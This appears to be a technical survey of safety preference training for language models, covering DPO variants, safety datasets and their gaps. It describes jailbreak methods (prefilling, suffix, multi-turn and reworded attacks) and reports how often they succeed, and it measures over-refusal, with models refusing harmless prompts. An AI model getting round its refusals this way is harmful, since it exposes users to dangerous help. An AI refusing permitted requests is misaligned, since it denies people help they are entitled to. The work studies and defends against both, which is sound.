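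The first term is SFT on the refusal, and its weight doesn't shrink as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The model sees the request followed by the opening of a harmful answer, and learns to refuse from there. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, and pushes less strongly once that answer is unlikely. A variant called W-DOOR gives extra weight to tokens important for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the probabilities of a DPO-trained model with those of the reference model. Both methods add SFT on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities.

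The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 400 harmful prompts and measured attack success rates. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues from it. A suffix attack adds text tuned by an algorithm to the request. The SFT and DPO runs below also used harmful openings in training.

| Method | Prefilling attack | Suffix attack | Multi-turn attack |
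|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

The prefilling results support the diagnosis. SFT alone achieved most of DOOR's advantage over DPO, which suggests that DPO was training the refusals too weakly. After a harmful opening, the DPO model also gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. The suffix attack results give less support, because DPO did slightly better than SFT there. None of the methods helped much against multi-turn attacks. In an over-refusal test, W-DOOR refused 44.0% of prompts, compared with 40.9% for the original model and 45.6% for DPO.

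Manacá doesn't fit this diagnosis. In its second attempt, the refusals gained far more log probability than the harmful answers lost, and the model still complied. DPO apparently changed the first few tokens of Manacá's responses too little, which may be why it failed. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that DPO mainly altered those tokens in Llama's responses, so it may fail there because it changes little else.

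### Uneven learning from the two sides of a pair

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, propose that a model learns unevenly from the chosen and rejected responses. They measure how closely the model connects a response with its prompt by

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x),$$

where $H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt and $H(y\mid x)$ is its uncertainty with the prompt. They call this comprehension, which is a generous name for it.

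They split 20,000 pairs from SafeRLHF at the median difference in $I$ between the two responses. DPO on the half with larger differences produced higher margins but less safe models than DPO on the other half. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the safety score was 1.28 points lower on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points lower on XSTest's unsafe prompts, though 4 points on XSTest is only eight prompts.

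Balanced DPO multiplies the two halves of the margin by different weights:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\lambda_w\Delta(y_w)-\beta\lambda_l\Delta(y_l)\big),$$

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}},\qquad \lambda_l=2-\lambda_w.$$

The response with the higher $I$ gets the lower weight, and α controls how large the difference is. The researchers set α to 1.5. At that setting, if the chosen response's $I$ is twice the rejected one's, the chosen response gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48. A further factor scales the loss to keep the overall strength of each update in line with ordinary DPO.

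On StrongREJECT, the share of safe responses rose as follows.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |

Balanced DPO also did better than DPO against suffix attacks on all three models, though only slightly on Vicuna. On Mistral, DPO lowered the share of safe responses under that attack from 77.0% to 65.3%, while Balanced DPO raised it to 81.8%. On Qwen, the new weights alone raised the StrongREJECT score by 1.3 points over DPO and the extra factor alone raised it by 2.6, but together they raised it by 8.

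The 8-point gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers compared values of α on StrongREJECT itself. They also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show whether the model became better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more requests of every kind.

Balanced DPO and DOOR change DPO in opposite ways on harmful prompts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that the safe response to a harmful prompt usually has the higher $I$, so Balanced DPO typically reduces the push towards the refusal and increases the push against the harmful answer. DOOR keeps the push towards the refusal at full strength, on the reasoning that DPO already favours suppressing the harmful answer. Each method beat ordinary DPO in its own paper's tests, but the two papers used different training data and mostly different attacks. The Balanced DPO paper cites DOOR but does not test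 it.

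## What safety preference data has to cover

A large, carefully labelled safety dataset can still miss most of the ways a request can be harmful. For example, a dataset that covers fifty kinds of crime is of limited use for a model used by Portuguese speakers if every prompt is in English. The invented examples below show seven ways a request can differ from those in the training pairs.

| What varies | A request in the training pairs | A request they might lack |
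|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Help with a burglary | Help with insurance fraud |
| Severity | A cruel prank | An attack on a town's water supply |
| Phrasing | A plain request | The same request, reworded to hide its purpose |
| Intent | A question from someone who says they want revenge | The same question with no reason given |
| Images | A written request | A short question about a photograph |
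| Language | A request in English | The same request in Amharic |
| Right response | A request to decline | A question about a risky medicine that needs a careful answer |

Studies of what DPO changes inside a model suggest that safety training doesn't erase the model's ability to do harm, which makes these gaps matter more.

### Harmful behaviour remains after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, write less toxic text. In each layer of this model, 4,096 neurons each add a fixed list of numbers, $v_i$, to the hidden embedding. The text so far determines how active each neuron is, $m_i$, so together they add

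$$\sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Some of these lists make swear words and insults more likely. To find them, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden embeddings, then looked for neurons whose lists pointed in the same direction as the classifier's.

Lee and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs in which the model's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence was preferred to one they had steered towards toxicity. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the words that the toxic neurons promote hardly changed. Instead, small adjustments throughout the model shifted the hidden embeddings so that they activated these neurons less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it, and they could bring the behaviour back by reactivating the neurons.

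*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that these neurons explain only a small part of the effect. In four models that had not yet gone through DPO, setting the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity produced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity that DPO achieved. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, which left a modest net reduction. But the neurons' lists were again almost identical before and after training, so the finding that DPO leaves the underlying material in place still holds.

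Both studies concern avoiding toxic language, which isn't the same as refusing to help with a crime. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) consider safety training more broadly. They report in *Addition by Subtraction* that safe behaviour can depend on few neurons and that preference training can spread it across more neurons. If training leaves the harmful behaviour in the model, a request unlike any in the training pairs may trigger it.

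### Kinds of harm and their severity

HH-RLHF, one of the oldest and most popular preference datasets, has a helpful part and a harmless part. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model and then judged which of two responses was more harmful. Nobody gave them a definition of harm, and their prompts ranged from questions about violent crimes to a question about what the model would write with alphabet soup.

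Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations in the harmless part, or a tenth of them. The model declined or explained why the subject was harmful in only 11.8%. In another 44.5%, the model was harmless because it had failed, for example by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had presumably chosen them because the alternative was worse. At most about one pair in eight could therefore have contrasted a proper refusal with harmful compliance. The researchers annotated each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

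They also trained three older models with SFT and then DPO, using either only the helpful part of the dataset or all of it. None of the models had extensive safety training beforehand. The table gives refusal rates on XSTest.

| Starting model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Whole dataset | 61.2% | 33.7% |
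| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Whole dataset | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Whole dataset | 62.5% | 26.0% |

This experiment shows quite directly what happens when the data leave out harm altogether, although it doesn't isolate the effect of DPO because the SFT data also differed. The higher refusal rates are less impressive than they look because Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches a model apologising for not understanding. They noticed more such apologies after training on the whole dataset, probably because so many of its chosen responses are failures.

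HH-RLHF does not label the severity of harm. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that does, with 44,600 prompts and about 265,000 answers. Each answer has a safety label, and the annotations cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The dataset also includes 166,800 comparisons, some with separate labels for the more helpful answer and the less harmful one.

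Severity labels matter because an overall safety score can hide failures on severe cases. In this dataset, 72.5% of unsafe answers are moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe. On a test with the same proportions, a model that handled every minor and moderate case safely but failed every severe one would still score 86%. However, the labels are hard to produce automatically. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the dataset identified 85% of moderate cases, 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

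Some of the 19 categories overlap. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, for instance, have a correlation of 0.55. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset focuses on English and needs expert annotation for law, medicine and finance. Models wrote at least 77% of the prompts, so the prompts may differ from what people ask in practice. The answers came from three models derived from Llama, so the pairs are off-policy for almost any model trained on them.

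### Do lessons about one harm carry over to another?

No dataset can include every harm, so developers depend on safety training carrying over to harms the data leaves out. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested this with Egida, a dataset that began with 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. The researchers expanded it to 61,830 by rewording the requests in ways meant to get past a model's refusals. They trained on violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate, misinformation and self-harm, then tested on weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health, using different styles of rewording.

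One study gave extra DPO training to four chat models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5. The rejected response in each pair was an unsafe answer the model itself had written, and the chosen response was a safe answer from an unrelated model. Attack success rates on topics and attack styles not seen in training fell by 10% to 30%. Three of the models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen model improved steadily as the data grew. Training cost as little as $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

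Egida's pairs prefer another model's answer to the model's own only where a judge had marked the model's own answer as unsafe. The success of these pairs also helps to explain why DPO worked badly for Wang and colleagues, who always preferred the other model's answer.

Egida shows that safety training can transfer to new harms, but the conditions were favourable. Meta and Alibaba had already given these models safety training, probably on many of the held-out topics, so the new pairs may have strengthened refusals the models had already learned. The training and test topics were also similar, with bioterrorism in the training set and bioweapons in the test set. A harder test would start from a model without safety training and hold out a less related topic, for example by training only on violence and testing on financial fraud.

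After training, attack success rates varied little between unseen topics but considerably between unseen styles of rewording. The models were also vulnerable to different styles, so a developer can't assume that a style that no longer works on one model will fail on another, even in the same family.

### Risky words and bad intentions

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) separately study requests that involve dangerous material without bad intent, which they call explicit harm, and requests that have bad intent but no dangerous material, which they call implicit harm. These names are confusing, since the bad intent in implicit harm may be obvious, as in an insult, which is one of their examples.

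For the first kind, the model often has to know a fact. Acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller, also known as paracetamol, while acetomorphine is heroin. Questions about taking them look almost the same. A model that has learned to refuse any question that seems to be about a drug will refuse to help people with headaches, and one that doesn't recognise the name acetomorphine may give advice on taking heroin.

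Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B Instruct on about 260,000 general examples with varying amounts of safety data. The model learned to respond safely to bad intent from relatively few examples of that kind, and adding more than about 3,000 helped little. Its safety score on dangerous material kept rising as they added up to 100,000 examples, but never reached 90%.

They attribute this ceiling to missing knowledge, and a further experiment supports that explanation. When the model could look up information and was prompted to check its own answer, its score on dangerous material rose from 72.9% to 90.1% without any more training. Because the experiment changed both things at once, some of the gain may have come from the checking. Still, the result suggests that some failures that look like gaps in preference data are gaps in the model's knowledge of subjects such as pharmacology, and that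 pairs preferring a refusal to an answer are an inefficient way to teach that knowledge.

### Harm that nobody mentions

In other cases, a request is dangerous even though neither its wording nor its intent suggests harm. For example, someone might send a photograph of a charcoal grill inside a closed tent and ask how to keep it burning all night. They only want to stay warm, but following an accurate answer could kill them with carbon monoxide.

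*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 455 questions with images in which the danger lies in what would happen next. GPT-5.1 completely missed the risk in 34.5% of cases, but in only 1.5% when the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious purpose. Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open model, missed it in 67.5% of the original cases and 8.1% of the rewritten ones. The researchers had kept cases that leading models got wrong, so these rates overstate how often models miss such risks in ordinary use, and the difference between the two versions is more informative.

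Standard safety pairs widened this difference for LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older model. When the question stated a bad purpose, DPO on BeaverTails-V, a safety dataset with images, cut the model's 54.5% failure rate by 38.9 percentage points. When the question didn't, DPO cut the 92.3% failure rate by only 14.1 points. Training therefore removed about 70% of the failures on stated intent and 15% of those on hidden consequences.

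Newer models gained less or got worse. The table shows how often they missed hidden dangers after DPO on BeaverTails-V, after DPO on SPA-VL (a similar dataset), and after the researchers' own method.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 67.5% |
| DPO on SPA-VL | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| DPO on BeaverTails-V | 70.5% | 78.7% |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 7.3% | 5.7% |

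Wen and colleagues argue that Qwen3-VL could already produce better reasoning than the answers in the pairs contained, so it mostly learned the format of those answers. Among the tokens whose probabilities changed most, 56.1% were punctuation. The pairs were also off-policy, which may have contributed.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem here, as it was with drug names. When the researchers put written safety rules for the relevant category in the prompt, Qwen3-VL's failure rate fell from 67.5% to 16.7% with no training at all. Their method tries to make this behaviour permanent. It uses reinforcement learning and gives each token a score,

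$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,C,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $C$ stands for the rules. The score is positive when the rules make a token more probable. The method uses these scores to adjust how much credit each token receives for the quality of the whole answer.

The improvement is large, but it leaves open whether DPO can teach a model to foresee consequences. Wen and colleagues trained their own models on 5,000 examples from BeaverTails-V plus 1,583 examples of hidden dangers, which the DPO models' training data lacked. Running DPO on preference pairs built from the same 1,583 examples would show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from training on hidden dangers.

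The agents in Plaut's experiments faced a similar difficulty with legitimate tasks.

### Other languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on only English pairs made several multilingual models less toxic in other languages as well.

The explanation resembles the one for GPT-2. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, some of the same neurons promote toxic text in more than one language, so training that reduces their activity in English also reduces it in other languages. The size of the effect in another language depends on how similarly the model represents that language and English. It was predictable from how well the model's internal representations matched sentences with their translations.

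This also suggests that English safety pairs will help less in languages the model has read little of, because it will probably match their sentences with English ones less well. The study couldn't test this because its automated toxicity scorer supported only languages with a medium or large amount of available text. It also didn't measure insults specific to one culture, which English pairs are unlikely to cover. Producing less toxic text is different from refusing dangerous requests, so it remains unclear how well refusals learned in English transfer to other languages.

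### How many pairs, and how different

Adding more safety data brings diminishing returns and eventually does damage. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with different amounts of safety data and tested it on three sets of requests, one of which came from users of their company's search app. The first three columns of results show the percentage of safe responses, and the last shows the average score on general benchmarks.

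| Safety training | BeaverTails | WildChat | Search app | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 80.6 | 53.8 | 67.3 |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 97.2 | 90.3 | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 99.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 59.8 |
| Tan and colleagues' method, 14,000 | 98.2 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 67.9 |

Going from 20,000 to 60,000 examples added 6.6 points on the search-app requests but lowered general ability by 7.5 points. The bottom row combines 10,000 examples of dangerous material, 3,000 of bad intent and 1,000 with both. This mix did far better than the 60,000 examples on the hardest test and slightly worse on the other two. Tan and colleagues had also changed the DPO loss to ignore parts of the responses that seemed less relevant to safety. They report that this change improved on ordinary DPO with the same amount of safety data, so the mix of examples doesn't explain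 all of the improvement.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, kept the loss fixed and changed only which pairs they used. They pooled five safety datasets with 259,000 pairs and selected 30,000, or 11.6%, that differed from one another as much as possible. For each pair they started from the difference between the average hidden embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, which roughly shows the direction in which the pair would push the model. They gave each pair a strength $q$ and each two pairs a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1. For two pairs, their measure of coverage is essentially

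$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-K^2).$$

Suppose the selection contains one pair with a strength of 2. Adding another pair of strength 2 that nearly duplicates it, with $K=0.99$, gives a coverage of about 0.32. Adding a pair of strength 1 that is very different from it, with $K=0.1$, gives 3.96, so the method takes the weaker pair. For larger selections, the same calculation uses the determinant of a matrix, and the full method adds a small bonus for strength.

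The table shows the average percentage of attacks that failed across four tests.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 61.6 |
| Random 30,000 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| Selected 30,000 | 96.6 | 77.3 |
| All 259,000 | 97.7 | 74.4 |

Training on the selected pairs worked nearly as well as training on the full pool for Llama, and better for Gemma. Training on randomly selected pairs worked much worse, so using a smaller dataset was not enough. The advantage over random pairs was smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. On one test of 200 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 51% of the time before training, 7% after DPO on random pairs and 3.5% after DPO on selected pairs, a difference of seven prompts between the two DPO runs.

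Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues seem to disagree about the value of variety. They trained on one to six topics and one to twelve styles of rewording, and found that the number of pairs mattered more than the number of topics or styles. The two results may be compatible, because a topic label is a crude measure of difference. Two requests about cybercrime can teach a model quite different things, and a request about arson may add little to one about vandalism. Zhang and colleagues measured differences inside the model instead. But their method can only select from existing pairs, so it can't fill a gap that all five datasets share.

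### Risky requests that deserve an answer

Covering more harmful requests can make a model refuse harmless ones that use the same words. In HH-RLHF, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues took XSTest's questions about discrimination and swapped in different groups. GPT-2 Large, trained on all of HH-RLHF, refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

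They then removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such words and retrained the model. It refused fewer safe questions about almost every group. On the original XSTest, refusals fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for safe prompts, but also from 61.2% to 49.2% for unsafe ones. Deleting the sensitive material therefore isn't a good remedy. The data need harmless questions about the same groups, with a helpful answer preferred to a needless refusal.

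Over-refusal also grew with the amount of data for some models in the Egida experiments. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of harmless requests after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of one set of harmless requests and 70% of a harder set. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues nevertheless advise against mixing safe data with the unsafe requests. That advice may be reasonable for a top-up of 2,000 pairs, since refusals of harmless requests changed little at that size, but it looks risky for a much larger run.

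If someone wants to heat a tent with a charcoal grill, neither a refusal nor a straightforward answer is good enough. In a useful comparison pair, the preferred answer warns about carbon monoxide and suggests a warmer sleeping bag, while the rejected one explains how to bank the coals. A model can't learn this distinction from data that contain only refusals and compliant answers. Writing such pairs also requires someone who knows the danger, and that person is harder to find for medicine or law than for camping.

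## Labels and losses when helpfulness and safety conflict

Suppose someone asks a model how to break into a neighbour's house. One answer explains which windows to try and what tools to bring, and the other refuses. A rater judging helpfulness picks the instructions, while a rater judging safety picks the refusal. Ordinary DPO accepts only one winner per pair, so a developer who has both labels must decide how to combine them.

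Using the helpfulness label alone would train the model to give burglary instructions. Including the pair twice, once with each label, wouldn't help either, because the two copies would cancel out and leave the odds between the two answers unchanged from SFT.

How often the labels conflict depends on the raters' instructions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, give the example of someone who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. They told their own human raters to mark an answer with practical tips as helpful but harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, raters often marked such an answer as less helpful than advice on calming down. A dataset's helpfulness labels may therefore include some judgement about safety.

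### One ranking from two labels

Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) merges the helpfulness and safety labels into a single ranking. To show why this might be necessary, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B, the pretrained model behind Zephyr, on different sets of preference data. One set mixed 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback with 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. For DPO on this mixture, the preferred answer was the more helpful one in the UltraFeedback pairs and the safer one in the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

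The table gives each model's score on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of its answers to harmful prompts that HarmBench's classifier judged harmless.

| Preference data | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | DPO | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| Safety only | DPO | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| Mixture | DPO | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| Mixture | IPO | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Mixture | BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

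Helpfulness-only training left more than a third of the answers harmful, and safety-only training produced a poor assistant. DPO on the mixture produced the most harmful model of all, rather than one in between as might be expected. Zhang and colleagues think the helpfulness pairs dominated the training. The first row isn't directly comparable because it appears to be the released Zephyr model, which had different SFT. But the SFT for the mixed models included safety data, which should have made them safer.

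Identity preference optimisation (IPO) used the same mixed labels as DPO and still reached 89.8%, so the labels can't be the only problem. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers widens. IPO replaces it with a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed gap.

BFPO also uses a squared loss, but the target gap depends on the safety labels. Its ranking puts safe, helpful answers first and safe, unhelpful ones second. Harmful answers that are of little use come third, and detailed harmful answers come last. Write $y_1$ for the more helpful answer in a pair and $y_2$ for the less helpful one, and let $s$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The combined label is

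$$g=\tfrac{3}{2}s_1-\tfrac{1}{2}s_2-\alpha,$$

and the loss, averaged over the pairs, is

$$\Big(\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_2)-\frac{g}{\tau}\Big)^2,$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is again the change in an answer's log probability since preference training began. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5 and τ to 0.01, which gives these targets.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Label $g$ | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
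| Safe | Harmful | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 50 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −0.5 | −50 |
| Harmful | Safe | −1 | −100 |

The burglary pair belongs in the last row. Its target is −100, which means the refusal should gain 100 in log probability relative to the break-in instructions. If both answers explained how to break in, training would favour the less useful explanation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, minimising this loss gives the same best model as reinforcement learning with a particular reward. That reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, with a constant added to each score before multiplying.

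It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new labels. BFPO also drew equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples for each training step. Without that balancing, and with α set to zero, BFPO's share of harmless answers fell to 88.8%, slightly below IPO's, although its AlpacaEval score rose to 15.6. This suggests that the squared loss and the balancing produced most of the improvement in safety.

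A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the labels. Zhang and colleagues had Zephyr answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice each, kept about 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful answers, and used a classifier to label the answers. Further training on these pairs raised Zephyr's share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8% with BFPO, compared with 74.4% for DPO and 72.8% for IPO. However, the same classifier scored the test answers, so BFPO may have learned some of the classifier's quirks.

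### Putting safety first

A simpler option is to label the pairs with the safety-first rule that Xu and colleagues used for SafeRLHF, then train with ordinary DPO. Under this rule, the preferred answer is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. In the burglary pair, the preferred answer is therefore the refusal.

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tested the rule as a baseline. With Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the average harmlessness score from −2.27 to −0.17. The scoring model treats answers that score below zero as unsafe, so the average was still slightly in the unsafe range after training.

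When both answers are harmful, one of them still wins and training makes it more likely. SafeDPO avoids this by leaving such pairs out.

SafeDPO needs a helpfulness preference for each pair and a safety label for each answer. If the more helpful answer is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair as it is. If only the less helpful answer is safe, it reverses the preference so that the safe answer is preferred. If neither is safe, it drops the pair. The table shows which answer is preferred under each approach.

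| Approach | Burglary pair | Two harmful answers | Two safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | Instructions | More helpful | More helpful |
| Safety-first rule | Refusal | Less harmful | More helpful |
| BFPO | Refusal | Less helpful | More helpful |
| SafeDPO | Refusal, with an extra margin | Neither; pair dropped | More helpful |

Apart from the extra margin, SafeDPO differs from the safety-first rule only in dropping pairs where both answers are harmful. Xu and colleagues had therefore already tried SafeDPO's way of handling the data in 2024 and found that it made their model safer.

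### The SafeDPO loss

Kim and colleagues print the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta;\Delta)=-\mathbb{E}_{T(D)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y_l\mid x)}-(\tilde h_l-\tilde h_w)\Delta\right)\right].$$

$T(D)$ is the dataset after swapping and dropping, and the tildes mark the winner and loser in that dataset. The safety label $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The Δ here is a fixed number that the developer chooses, unlike the $\Delta(y)$ in the BFPO loss.

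For a pair of safe answers, the last term is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. For a safe answer against an unsafe one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$. Kim and colleagues set Δ to 10 and β to 0.1, so the burglary pair starts training with a weight of 0.99995, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The weight drops to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 10. By then the refusal has gained 100 in log probability relative to the instructions, which is also BFPO's target.

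A very large Δ keeps the weight close to one throughout training, which makes the update similar to unlikelihood training and so risks repetitive text. Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness declined when Δ was 50.

### What the theory guarantees

SafeDPO's theory adds a strict condition to the objective behind DPO: the model must never give an unsafe answer. Kim and colleagues build this in by replacing the reward with

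$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe},\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best model now multiplies the reference model's probability for an unsafe answer by zero, so it never gives one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a safe answer would always be preferred to an unsafe one, so SafeDPO can swap the two answers in the burglary pair without anyone relabelling them.

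Kim and colleagues prove that when Δ is zero, the loss on the rearranged data equals the DPO loss on comparisons generated by the new reward. They also prove that Δ doesn't change which models are optimal. They assume that rewards are bounded and that for every prompt the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least some fixed $\delta>0$. The second assumption is mild, since a refusal is nearly always possible. The argument also depends on correct safety labels.

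These results describe the best possible model, which training may not reach. Because the refusal is always preferred to the instructions, no finite margin between them minimises the loss, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the model moves. Xu and colleagues' counterexample also applies, since training could shift probability from the instructions to another burglary guide that isn't in the data.

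### SafeDPO against DPO and Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model that had undergone further SFT on PKU-SafeRLHF and trained it with several methods on about 27,000 pairs from that dataset. One method, Safe RLHF, uses PPO with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Helpfulness in the table is scaled so that the SFT model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest.

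| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.5% | 0.0 | – | – |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| DPO, safety labels | 75.7% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO, without pairs that an unsafe answer won | 49.8% | 9.1 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 | 100.0% | 12.4% |

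The second and third rows use the same pairs and differ only in the labels. With helpfulness labels, DPO made the model less safe than it had been after SFT. With safety labels, it made the model much safer but hardly more helpful.

The fourth row shows what happens if a developer deletes pairs like the burglary pair instead of swapping their labels. The share of safe answers was only about four points higher than the SFT model's. Filtering out bad labels isn't enough, because the model has to be trained on pairs in which the harmful answer is labelled as the worse one.

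The extra margin also seems to matter more than Kim and colleagues suggest. When they added a margin of 10 to DPO trained on safety labels, the share of safe answers rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, closing most of the gap to SafeDPO. However, they call the margin insufficient by itself, and SafeDPO without the margin was already about as safe as Safe RLHF.

Human raters saw little difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. On 100 test questions, they judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's safe, and rated about half of each model's answers helpful. They rated 86.8% of the SFT model's answers helpful but only 43% safe. Because the raters counted answering a harmful question as helpful, a safe model was bound to score lower on helpfulness.

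The choice of automatic judge made a bigger difference. Kim and colleagues also scored the models with a reward model very similar to the one used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF got the top helpfulness score of 10, and SafeDPO got 1.3. Independent judges did not reproduce this lead, so Safe RLHF had probably overfitted to its own reward model.

SafeDPO's clearest advantage is its short training time, about 23 minutes compared with nearly 10 hours for Safe RLHF including its reward and cost models. Its clearest weakness is over-refusal. It refused 31 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict ban on unsafe answers, which may make the model cautious about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

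### Limiting average harm

Constrained DPO (C-DPO) belongs to a family of methods that relax this ban. As Kim and colleagues describe them, these methods limit the average harm of the model's answers instead of forbidding each harmful one. If $c(x,y)$ is a cost that is positive for unsafe answers, the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\hat C,$$

where the developer chooses the limit $\hat C$. Suppose the refusal in the burglary pair has a cost of −1, the instructions have a cost of 4 and the limit is 0. A model that gave the instructions one time in five would meet the limit exactly, because $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times4=0$.

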